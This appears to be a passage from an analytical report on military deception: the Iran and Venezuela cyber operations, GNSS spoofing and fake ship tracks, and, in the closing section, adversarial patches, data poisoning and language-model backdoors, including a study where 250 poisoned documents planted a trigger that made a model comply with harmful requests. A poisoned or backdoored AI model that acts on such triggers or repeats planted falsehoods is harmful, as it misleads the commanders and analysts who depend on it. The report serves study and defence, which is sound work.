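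Outsiders could measure the collapse of Iran's internet but could infer little from it about the country's military radar networks, which may not use the public internet. Connectivity fell to 4 per cent of normal, according to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*. The Iranian government seems to have caused most of the fall, as it had during protests in January, although strikes may also have cut some fibre-optic cables. CSIS and Williams both point out that a government shutdown makes it harder to tell which failures an attacker caused.

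### Confusion without false data

Caine also said that the cyber and space operations were meant to "disrupt, disorient, and confuse the enemy". The word "confuse" does not necessarily mean that Cyber Command put false data on Iranian screens, as Stuxnet did at Natanz by replaying old readings. A commander who has lost contact with half the radars is confused even if the other half are reporting accurately. Earlier in the same briefing, Caine had said that attacks on command posts, missile sites and ships would "daze and confuse" the Iranians, so he evidently did not use the word only for deception. The space analyst Charles Galbreath used it in the same way in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*, when he spoke of denying Iran its satellite links "to confuse their command and control".

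Later disclosures have not changed this. At an April 2026 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), Senator Jack Reed said the committee had heard in closed session about the cyber activities in Midnight Hammer and Absolute Resolve. In public, General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, said only that cyber and physical attacks had worked together. EconoTimes' *DIA Reports U.S. and Iran Took Offensive Space Actions* (2026) reports that in October the Defense Intelligence Agency described offensive moves by both countries against each other's space capabilities. Jamming a satellite would count as such a move but requires no false data.

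Reportedly Israeli hackers took over the popular prayer-time app BadeSaba and several Iranian news websites that day. They used the app to tell users that help had arrived and to urge soldiers to lay down their weapons. The messages were open propaganda sent to the public rather than to radar crews. Ships in the Gulf also received fake satellite-navigation signals, but Williams could not say who had sent them.

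The officials' silence about false data is only weak evidence that there was none. A government that had fooled an air-defence network would have good reason to keep quiet, because it would want to do it again. But the claim that false data was used still needs evidence, and so far it has less than the story about Syria in 2007, which at least had the support of anonymous specialists.

### Cyber attacks beside jamming, stealth and bombs

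Nobody outside the US government can say how much Cyber Command contributed to the success, because US forces combined cyber operations with other methods. In Midnight Hammer, the bombers were protected by stealth, decoys, escorting fighters and Space Force jamming units, and they also benefited from Israel's air campaign. Caine said the planners had used the "preparatory work" of the previous week and a half in choosing their approach. The B-2s would probably have reached their targets without any hacking, but planners sending fourteen people over Iran had good reason to want extra protection.

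The Venezuelan raid was only partly protected. The helicopters came under fire at Maduro's compound, one aircraft was damaged, and more shooting followed as the force withdrew. Soldiers who can hear a helicopter overhead can shoot at it without a radar network. Hurel argues that the mission depended on disabling the air defences, which jamming or bombs could have done with or without a blackout.

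Former military hackers are sceptical about using cyber attacks in place of weapons. One of them says in Breaking Defense's *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace* that once the shooting has started, a cyber attack is rarely a meaningful improvement on standard munitions. Bombing a radar is more likely to disable it, and the radar stays broken. A cyber attack is better before the first explosion, because a bomb would give the raid away. Montgomery thinks that hackers go first so that more missiles get through. The damage from a cyber attack is also reversible, which matters to civilians if the target is a power grid or a phone network.

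Cyber spying may have contributed more than cyber disruption. In RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, Hurel expects the intelligence role of cyber operations in the Iran war to prove as consequential as the disruptive one. The Khamenei strike supports this, because cutting phone service near the compound would have achieved nothing if the attackers had not known that Khamenei was there. That knowledge came partly from a CIA human source.

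Officials make larger claims. Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the April hearing, said the three operations showed that cyber capabilities could be a "force multiplier unlike any other". He has seen classified evidence that outsiders have not. But the hearing was about next year's budget, and Senator Mike Rounds had said at an earlier hearing that public interest in the Venezuelan raid could help Cyber Command find recruits. Sources told DefenseScoop in 2025 that many parts of the Defense Department want a role in a famous operation to prove their value.

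### How long the advantage lasted

Tom Uren argues that US and Israeli dominance of Iran's networks paid off "only for a few hours". About four hours into the attack, the Iranian government shut down the internet nationwide. Uren doubts that the hacking was the only reason, since the government usually responds to unrest this way. But he thinks the shutdown points to a general limit on cyber campaigns, because the more damage they do, the more likely the victim is to disconnect. The intelligence also lost value because Israel had used the cameras to learn officials' daily routines, which the officials abandoned for bunkers once bombs were falling.

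The former operators quoted by Breaking Defense give another reason for a short useful life. An attacker who uses hard-won access to a network to break something usually loses both the access and the intelligence it provided. One of them cites Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat at the start of its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The attack briefly disrupted Ukrainian long-range communications, but Russia lost a valuable source of intelligence and pushed Ukraine towards Starlink, which was faster, cheaper and unreadable to Russian intelligence.

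The four-hour figure fits phones, cameras and apps better than radars, because it measures how long Iran took to close its public internet. Air-defence networks may have recovered sooner or later than that. Caine, speaking 57 hours into the war, said the two commands had "continuously layered effects" in support of the bombing. Iran's defences remained dangerous for weeks. Reed mentioned an American F-15 shot down over Iran in April, though he did not say whether the weapon that hit it depended on a radar network.

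But a few hours of blindness can be enough. The bombs and missiles of Midnight Hammer hit all three sites within 25 minutes. In Venezuela, the helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 a.m. and were back over the sea at 3:29. Even in a longer war, aircraft can use a brief period of blindness to destroy the radars, after which it no longer matters whether the network recovers. Uren accepts that the advantage was very valuable for a surprise attack. His argument is strongest against the idea that hackers could keep an enemy blind throughout a war like Epic Fury, which the Pentagon says lasted until 5 May (LaPorta, 2026, *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*). The United States was also vulnerable to being blinded by ordinary weapons. General Stephen Whiting, who leads Space Command, acknowledged that strikes had hit key radars during the war (Novelly, 2026,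 *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*).

### Whether it would work against China

Erica Lonergan, who helped direct a congressional commission on cyber strategy, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were "ideal use cases" for supporting conventional forces with cyber operations. She welcomed that such operations were becoming routine, but said she would not draw conclusions from them about a conflict with an adversary like China.

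The details of the three operations support her caution. Venezuela had a decaying grid and air defences of doubtful quality. Iran was a harder target, and one of the officials who spoke to The Record put it in the same class as China and Russia. But Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week before Midnight Hammer. In all three cases the United States chose the date, so its hackers could prepare for a known hour. In a war that China started, they might have to use whatever access they had, against a country with far more radars and people defending its networks. China could also launch its own cyberattacks first. At the April hearing, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, said that adversaries were already placing disruptive tools inside American infrastructure to hinder military deployments. Her example was Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links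 to China.

There is little reliable public evidence of how Chinese or Russian analysts have interpreted the operations. Hurel wrote after the Venezuelan raid that both countries were taking note of how the Americans had combined their methods, but she cited no analyst from either. Like other outsiders, those analysts would have difficulty judging how much the cyber attacks contributed, because the United States has announced that they worked but has not revealed what they did. A Chinese planner might overestimate what Cyber Command can do and spend heavily on defending networks, or might conclude that bombs and jammers were mainly responsible for the operations' success.

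## False positions of ships and aircraft

There is far more public evidence of falsified satellite navigation than of falsified air-defence data in Iran or Venezuela. Ships broadcast the positions their receivers compute, and anyone with an antenna can record them. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* reports that two weeks into the 2026 war with Iran, the recordings showed supertankers circling over land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant.

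### How a receiver finds its position

GPS, the American system, is one of several global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS. Each satellite transmits the time and its own orbit from about 20,000 kilometres up. A receiver on a ship measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance. Three such distances would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. Its clock is cheap, however, and an error of one thousandth of a second would make every distance wrong by 300 kilometres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite. For each satellite:

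measured distance = true distance to the satellite + c × clock error

Here c is the speed of light. Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves for its three coordinates and the clock error.

In spoofing, a transmitter on the ground imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna. Its operator chooses a false position and gives each counterfeit signal the timing it would have there. If the transmitter's signal is much stronger than the faint ones from space, the receiver locks onto it. The trip from the transmitter to the ship adds a delay, but the delay is the same for every counterfeit signal:

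measured distance = distance from the false position to the satellite + distance from transmitter to ship + c × clock error

The receiver cannot separate the last two terms, so it treats both as clock error and computes the false position. Two ships ten kilometres apart will therefore appear at the same point.

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise so that a receiver reports no position, whereas spoofing makes it report a false one. Kusier (2026), in *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts and the shadow fleet*, notes that the false position also goes to other equipment on the bridge, such as the electronic chart. Kusier thinks the most dangerous false position is one that is wrong by just enough to take a ship out of its channel.

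The format of the civilian GPS signal is public, so anyone can generate a convincing copy. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), says that many ships receive only the original civilian signal, as do the receivers built into aircraft. Military signals are encrypted, so an adversary without the key cannot compute them in advance but could still record and rebroadcast them. A receiver that accepted the copy would compute the position of the recording antenna. Encryption also does not prevent jamming.

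Most spoofing in war zones is probably aimed at drones and missiles, but it also affects ships. Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran was spoofing ships near Hormuz. In Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*, Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation thought it more likely that Iran's neighbours had switched on their drone defences, although he also believed that Iran was trying to stop ships from using the strait.

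### Warships that were somewhere else

Large ships must carry AIS, the automatic identification system, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio to help prevent collisions. If a ship's GPS receiver is spoofed, its AIS will broadcast a false position. Someone can also fabricate AIS messages, because they carry no proof of who sent them. Public tracking websites accept data from volunteers' receiving stations, so a false track can enter their databases without anyone transmitting it at sea.

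Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, first noticed false positions with sailing boats. He explains in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* that the boats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although the data came from shore antennas with a range of about 60 miles. The boats were entries in simulated races that someone had fed into a public tracking site.

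In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bergman found a pattern peculiar to the false messages in their less visible parts and searched a global database for it. The pattern appeared in messages for nearly a hundred vessels between August 2020 and July 2021, almost all of them American or European warships. Only shore stations, and no satellites, had received the suspect positions.

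Bergman then compared the tracks with images from two European satellites, one of which uses radar, which works through cloud. For 15 ships from seven countries, he had images covering the suspect position at the right time, and none of the ships was there. When the same ships were broadcasting normally, the images always showed a ship at the broadcast position. The 100-metre US survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen* was missing from a radar image that clearly showed two fishing trawlers about a third of its length. An image of the sea off Ireland showed none of the six warships that AIS had placed there that day, including the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth*.

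This is strong evidence for those 15 ships. The evidence for the rest is indirect because no satellite passed at the right moment. One of the unconfirmed tracks took the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles into Russian waters near Kaliningrad. Bergman could not determine who made the tracks or how they entered the data. Many showed NATO ships intruding on Russian waters, which fits a strategy Westbrook (2023) identified of making navies look more provocative than they are. But two showed Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters.

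In the most dangerous example, in June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea while both ships were in port at Odesa in Ukraine. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed them still at the dock, roughly 300 kilometres away. *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship* (Goward, 2021) notes that no other vessels seem to have been affected. A spoofing transmitter would probably have changed the reported positions of neighbouring ships too, so someone more likely invented the AIS messages.

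Four days later *Defender* did sail about 1.8 nautical miles into waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. There is no evidence that the false track influenced Russia's reaction, and RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* treats the two incidents as separate. This time *Defender* was broadcasting its true position. Bergman notes that if it had not been, a false track could easily have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring threateningly.

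In November 2026 someone seems to have invented an Iranian supertanker, the *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker". It appeared on tracking sites on a Sunday and by Monday had apparently sailed past the US naval blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that analysts doubted the ship existed because it had no permanent registration number or earlier voyages, and several other tracking services did not show it. Analysts suspected that Iran was sending a message to oil traders and the public, who could not check for the ship with radar and aircraft as US warships presumably could.

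### Counting the interference

Published figures for the Gulf measure different things. Bloomberg Law's *Nearly 1,000 Ships’ GPS Jammed Near Iran Daily, Navy Group Says* (2025) reports that a French naval liaison group put the average at 970 affected ships a day during the week after Israel and Iran began fighting in June 2025. In the first three days of the 2026 war, Lloyd's List counted 655 affected cargo-carrying ships and 1,735 separate events, which typically lasted three to four hours. It counted 276 affected ships on the first day, whereas Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, counted nearly 1,100 within 24 hours and more than 1,650 on 7 March. The difference may be partly because Lloyd's List counted only cargo ships. Both use the word "jamming" for ships that appeared in false places, so their totals do not separate blocked signals from falsified positions.

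The interference then eased, and by April JMIC (2026), a naval information centre that advises merchant ships, was calling it "sporadic and localised". It increased again in May, when about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at nearly 50 knots, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), by UKMTO, the British office that collects incident reports from shipping, shows that reports in August were still below their March peak. But AIS showed about 90 per cent fewer ships passing through Hormuz than before the war, so there were fewer receivers to disturb, and some crews had switched AIS off.

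By 12 November, JMIC was reporting that interference in the Gulf had increased. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that interference affected up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

Two monitoring stations on Poland's Baltic coast measure the signal directly. One is shielded from signals from the north-east, and comparing their readings helps to separate deliberate interference from ordinary signal loss. Kusier reports that in June 2026 they recorded eleven probable incidents totalling 63 hours and seven possible ones totalling 19 hours. Together these covered 11.39 per cent of the month, an average of nearly two hours and 45 minutes a day.

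Aviation authorities count incidents instead. Sweden recorded 55 in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025, according to The Insider. These are probably undercounts, since some foreign airlines report only to their own authorities, according to Polskie Radio. Latvia recorded 379 from January to April 2026, 5 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). Finland recorded a rise in spring 2026, but Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* attributes part of it to better monitoring equipment. So the steep growth up to 2025 seems real, but it is less clear that interference over the Baltic was still growing in 2026.

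There are fewer figures for the Black Sea. Spire, another company that sells tracking data, describes near-daily spoofing by spring 2025 in its *GNSS interference report* and quotes Romania's defence chief as saying that interference occurred weekly along the coast.

In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) tried to detect spoofing in both seas from AIS alone. Their software first looks for impossible speeds by dividing the distance between two reported positions by the time between them. A ship that seems to move 100 kilometres in ten minutes, for example, would need to travel at 600 kilometres an hour. It then keeps a jump only if at least two ships jumped from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres. The equations above predict this pattern for receivers locked onto one transmitter.

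Between December 2025 and February 2026 the software found repeated events around Kaliningrad and St Petersburg in the Baltic, and around Novorossiysk and Sevastopol in the Black Sea. It also flagged ships in Amsterdam, where Winkel and colleagues suspect faulty data. The method misses any attack on a single ship, and it cannot measure the size of an affected area, because ships also vanish from the data when they sail out of range of the shore stations.

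### Collisions and groundings

Investigators have struggled to prove that interference caused any particular accident. On 17 June 2025 the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided and caught fire near the Strait of Hormuz. The French liaison group thought interference probably made matters worse, and Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* points to sustained interference beforehand. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates blamed a misjudgement by one of the ships, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). The *Front Eagle*'s owner also called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict. Lloyd's List found interference with the ship's AIS on 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision, which weakens the case for a direct link.

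The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. Several analysts blamed spoofing, but the ship's operator has not confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. A Royal Institute of Navigation study, summarised in The Deep Dive's *Europe Threatens to Block Shadow Fleet Tankers as GPS Jamming Escalates*, linked at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 to satellite disruption. That is a small number given that hundreds of ships are affected every day. Most crews evidently notice or cope, although many ships in the Gulf were at anchor or staying away.

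A near grounding that involved no attacker shows how several people can miss a false position. On the Great Barrier Reef in May 2022, one of the three GPS units on the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* began giving wrong positions, probably because of a faulty antenna. The ship came within 200 metres of grounding, according to MarineLink's *Pilotage Concerns Raised After Near Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024). A traffic controller ashore received a grounding alert, but it looked so odd that the controller dismissed it as an error and did not give the crew timely advice, according to ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*.

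### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Claims of deception matter more when both sides have nuclear weapons. On 7 May 2025 India attacked sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, two weeks after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The fighting lasted four days. Both governments made claims about decoys, aircraft losses or hacking that outsiders could not check at the time.

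Indian media, citing unnamed defence officials, reported that India had flown unmanned aircraft made to look like fighters on radar. According to the reports, Pakistani crews switched on their radars to track the aircraft, revealing the radars' positions before India struck Pakistani air bases. The account is plausible, since other air forces have used the tactic and the CIA's ghost aircraft off Cuba provoked a similar reaction. But neither government has published radar recordings that show what Pakistani crews believed they were seeing.

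A second claim concerned decoys that a fighter tows on a cable to attract missiles. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, later six, including three French-built Rafales. Some commentators suggested that the missiles had hit towed decoys instead of Rafales. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, acknowledged on 31 May that India had lost aircraft but rejected the figure of six. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, later said he had seen evidence of three losses, one of them a Rafale. Decoys therefore cannot explain all the Pakistani claims, although either decoys or exaggeration might account for some of the difference between three and six.

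In August, India's air force chief said that India had destroyed six Pakistani aircraft, citing electronic tracking data. Pakistan denied losing any. A track that disappears from radar is weak evidence of a destroyed aircraft if the other side may have been flying decoys, so the Indian claim is uncertain, as are the Pakistani ones.

The best-supported explanation for the Rafale's loss, which Indian and Pakistani officials gave to Reuters, is that Indian pilots underestimated the range of Pakistan's Chinese-made missiles and thought they were at a safe distance. This explanation does not require false data. Pakistani officials also said they had used electronic attack to confuse the pilots. Indian officials disputed how well it had worked but conceded that it seemed to have disrupted their Russian-designed Sukhoi fighters.

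The cyber claims were easier to test. On 10 May Pakistani media reported that a cyber attack had disabled about 70 per cent of India's power grid. The Indian government called this false, and a blackout on that scale would have been obvious to hundreds of millions of people. In June Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told parliament that Pakistani hackers had turned off the floodlights at an Indian cricket ground, but offered no evidence. Invented attacks can still influence a crisis if leaders believe them or feel public pressure to retaliate. No published evidence shows that they did so in May 2025, or that false sensor data affected either country's decisions about nuclear weapons.

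### How quickly a check works

The quickest check on a satellite position is to compare it with inertial navigation, which measures a vehicle's own accelerations and turns and adds them up from a known starting point. Inertial navigation receives no outside signal, so a spoofer cannot reach it. The comparison reveals a sudden jump of 50 kilometres within seconds, but small inertial errors accumulate, and a good aircraft system may drift by about a nautical mile every hour. A spoofer who moves the reported position by half a nautical mile an hour can hide the change within that drift. Most merchant ships have no inertial system and rely on a compass and a speed log.

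Radar can expose a false GPS position in minutes if there is a coastline to compare with the chart. Humphreys adds that the radar must be disconnected from GPS, because many ships feed the satellite position into it. In open sea there may be nothing to compare with the chart, and Kusier warns that a crew may not discover the error until the ship approaches port. Radar can also help detect false AIS positions from other ships, though it doesn't identify those ships.

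Satellite images take longer. Bergman used a radar satellite that photographed any given place in Europe about every other day, and he needed months to find and confirm the false warship positions. Governments have more satellites and can also send an aircraft to look. Poland sends one whenever a Russian military aircraft flies over the Baltic with its transponder off.

Even that may be too slow for a missile. At 3:40 a.m. on 30 July 2026, Polish forces detected an unidentified object in their airspace and sent an F-16 to identify it. Six minutes later the object disappeared. The military had held its fire because the object was heading towards uninhabited land. A helicopter crew later found a crater, and fragments showed that the object was an armed Russian cruise missile. Vice Admiral Ewa Skoog Haslum, head of operations for Sweden's armed forces, said it was unclear at the time whether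 the missile had strayed through a navigation error or Russia was testing Poland's response.

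## Deceiving the AI systems that interpret sensor data

A headquarters at war receives more drone video, satellite imagery, intercepted signals and written reports than its staff can examine, so armed forces now use AI to sort this material first. An adversary can therefore try to fool the software as well as the people who rely on it.

### What the software does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted software to find vehicles and other objects in the footage. The project led to Palantir's Maven Smart System, a *decision support system*, which analyses information and presents assessments or options to commanders. The US military has used it for targeting decisions in the Iran war, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026). The paper adds that Russia, China and Israel are also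 adopting decision support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases. During Epic Fury, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

In such a system, an image classifier gives each part of a picture a score for a category such as "vehicle" and marks a vehicle if the score passes a threshold, much as a radar processor keeps an echo that is strong enough. A language model summarizes reports or uses them to answer questions.

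A human usually approves the AI system's output. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from a US think tank, warns that failures can still lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation when a human remains formally in control. Human reviewers are least likely to catch objects the software missed, because an image in which it found nothing may never reach an analyst.

### Where each attack acts

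An air force could paint its bombers' wings with a pattern that makes an enemy's AI classifier miss the aircraft in satellite images. The pattern creates an *adversarial input*, which causes the model to give a wrong answer without any change to the model itself.

The air force could instead have acted years earlier by slipping pictures of bombers labelled as cargo planes into the images the enemy used to train the classifier. This is *data poisoning*, and every copy of the trained model carries the fault. If the fault appears only when the input contains a particular mark or phrase, it is a *backdoor*, and the mark or phrase is its *trigger*.

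Instead of attacking the classifier, the air force could plant false reports that the bombers have moved to another base. Many language models search a document database or the web before they answer, so even a model that no one has tampered with could find the false reports and repeat them.

INSS, an Israeli security institute, compares an AI system to a three-storey building, with data at the bottom, the model's algorithms in the middle and the users' applications on top. False data entering at the bottom may produce a distorted assessment at the top. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer* that the users may never see the original manipulation.

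### Patterns that hide an object

To find an adversarial pattern, a computer tries one, measures the classifier's score, adjusts the pattern and repeats. The pattern must work from many angles and in different light, so the computer looks for:

best pattern = the pattern with the lowest average "vehicle" score over many viewing conditions

A pattern that fools a classifier is easiest to design with a copy of that classifier. An attacker without one has to design the pattern on a similar model and hope that it also works on the real one.

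Some patterns work well outside a computer. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modelling* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that hides its wearer from thermal-camera software. Insulating patches inside the clothing, placed in calculated positions, show up as dark squares in a thermal image. In real-world tests, the clothing defeated YOLOv9, a widely used detector, 80.11 per cent of the time indoors and 76.85 per cent outdoors. Randomly placed patches succeeded only 26.53 and 23.03 per cent of the time, so most of the effect came from the calculated layout.

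Zhu and colleagues also report that the clothing worked against detectors they had not used to design it. But they were hiding people from ordinary detection software. A drone looking for vehicles from high altitude would record far less detail, and its software might have been trained on military images.

The results from the air are weaker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, first added patterns to aerial pictures digitally. Their detector scored 56 per cent on a standard accuracy measure with unaltered pictures and 6 per cent when each car's roof carried a pattern calculated to fool it. Even a random pattern on the roof cut the score to 20 per cent, so covering part of the car accounted for much of the drop.

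In the digital test, strips laid around the car lowered the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a roof pattern. With printed patterns, the roof pattern worked better than the strips. Woo and Lee credit these physical results to a 2022 study in which Du and colleagues photographed cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. On a side street, the roof pattern cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, while the strips cut it to 43 per cent in one case and 75 per cent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips reduced their effect. A car may still be detected after a large drop in confidence if the score stays above the detection threshold.

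Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals that a printer could produce and that would fit on a flat part of a vehicle, allowing for detail lost at altitude. In their main set-up, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels across. The decals succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time in simulation. A physical test with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out a true success rate as high as 13.3 per cent.

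Shrestha and colleagues compared every result with a control decal of the same size. The calculated pattern's success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points above the control's against any of the four object detectors they tried. They cite an earlier study by Hartnett and colleagues, who tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the real-world threat may be lower than previous studies had suggested.

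Radar images are open to similar attacks, at least in theory. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that attackers with full knowledge of a radar-image classifier could use four simulated reflectors to make it give the wrong answer 69.1 per cent of the time.

An attacker needs no such knowledge to use an ordinary decoy. Russia sends cheap, unarmed drones alongside its armed ones. Each unarmed drone carries a lens that makes it look much like an armed Shahed on radar. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) says these decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. He thinks decoys can also fool or overload automated classifiers, but he calls this a proposal, not an observed result. A classifier trained on confirmed decoys might learn to recognise them. Maurin fought in Ukraine and now has a commercial interest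 in decoys, because he runs a company that develops them.

### How few documents can poison a model

Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would need more poisoned data because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

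The researchers then added the trigger to 300 test prompts. A hundred documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size of model. The largest models had trained on about 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poisoned share was:

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = about 0.00016 per cent

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues further trained an existing model on a mix of normal and poisoned examples. This time the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of normal examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

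An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text for this purpose, which is far more than 250 documents.

The study is weaker evidence about military systems. Operators would notice if a model produced gibberish. A backdoor that left one type of submarine out of every summary would be much harder to notice, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model anything so specific. They also did not test whether the backdoors from the first experiment would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In one experiment, more training on clean text weakened the backdoor. The study tested no image classifiers, and many models now in use are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

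A military attacker can get a trigger into the model's input more easily than other attackers can, because an intelligence system is supposed to take in whatever the enemy transmits, writes or paints on a hull.

A model's vulnerability depends partly on where its training data came from. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker warned in a paper for the AI Now Institute, reported by Defense One (2024), that adversaries could easily game commercial models used for military intelligence, which learn largely from public text. A classifier trained on a force's own imagery would be harder to reach. However, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, suggests that contaminated terrain data could make a reconnaissance classifier misread features of a battlefield. It argues that the United States must defend against data poisoning and could also use it covertly.

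A force that discovered a backdoor might also be unable to replace the model quickly. In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*), and the press was reporting difficulty removing Claude from critical systems. That dispute did not involve poisoning, but removing a poisoned model would pose a similar technical problem.

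### False material in the sources

An attacker who plants false sources doesn't need to influence training and can respond to current events. But the defender can remove a false document as soon as someone finds it, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

Intercepted radio traffic is an obvious place to plant false information. In January 2025, Maurin's unit near Pokrovsk did not know whether Russian soldiers had taken a trench. Maurin knew the Russians were listening, so he pretended on the radio to be inside the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to search the trench, which revealed who held it.

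The Russians who heard that call could send someone to check. A language model summarising thousands of intercepts could at most flag the call as unconfirmed, and a tired officer might skip the flag.

Attackers can reach public websites more easily. OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must* describes reports that Russia is filling the web with falsehoods so that future AI models will learn and repeat them. A false page can poison a model that trains on it or mislead an existing model that finds it in a search. Databases have the same weakness. Fake tracks of nearly a hundred warships remained in public ship-tracking data until Bergman looked for them, and software that used the data before then could have treated them as real voyages.

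### Counter-AI warfare

Chinese military writers treat an enemy's AI as a set of targets. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Graham and Singer, 2025) reviews their work and describes a doctrine called "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, divided this doctrine into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and advised attacking all three at once.

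Attacks on data include poisoned training examples and coatings or emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of a different one. Some devices also imitate another vehicle's engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses or trigger fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power can blind an AI system without falsifying any data, and they range from bombing data centres to flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise that the enemy's computers must process.

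Graham and Singer recount a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force, which used AI to help choose targets, appeared to destroy the Red force's artillery. But Red had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops, and Blue revealed its own positions by firing at them. The exercise controllers then announced that Blue had lost more than half its fire units. The winning commander gave this explanation, and the decoys could have fooled human gunners too, so the exercise doesn't show that Blue would have done better without AI.

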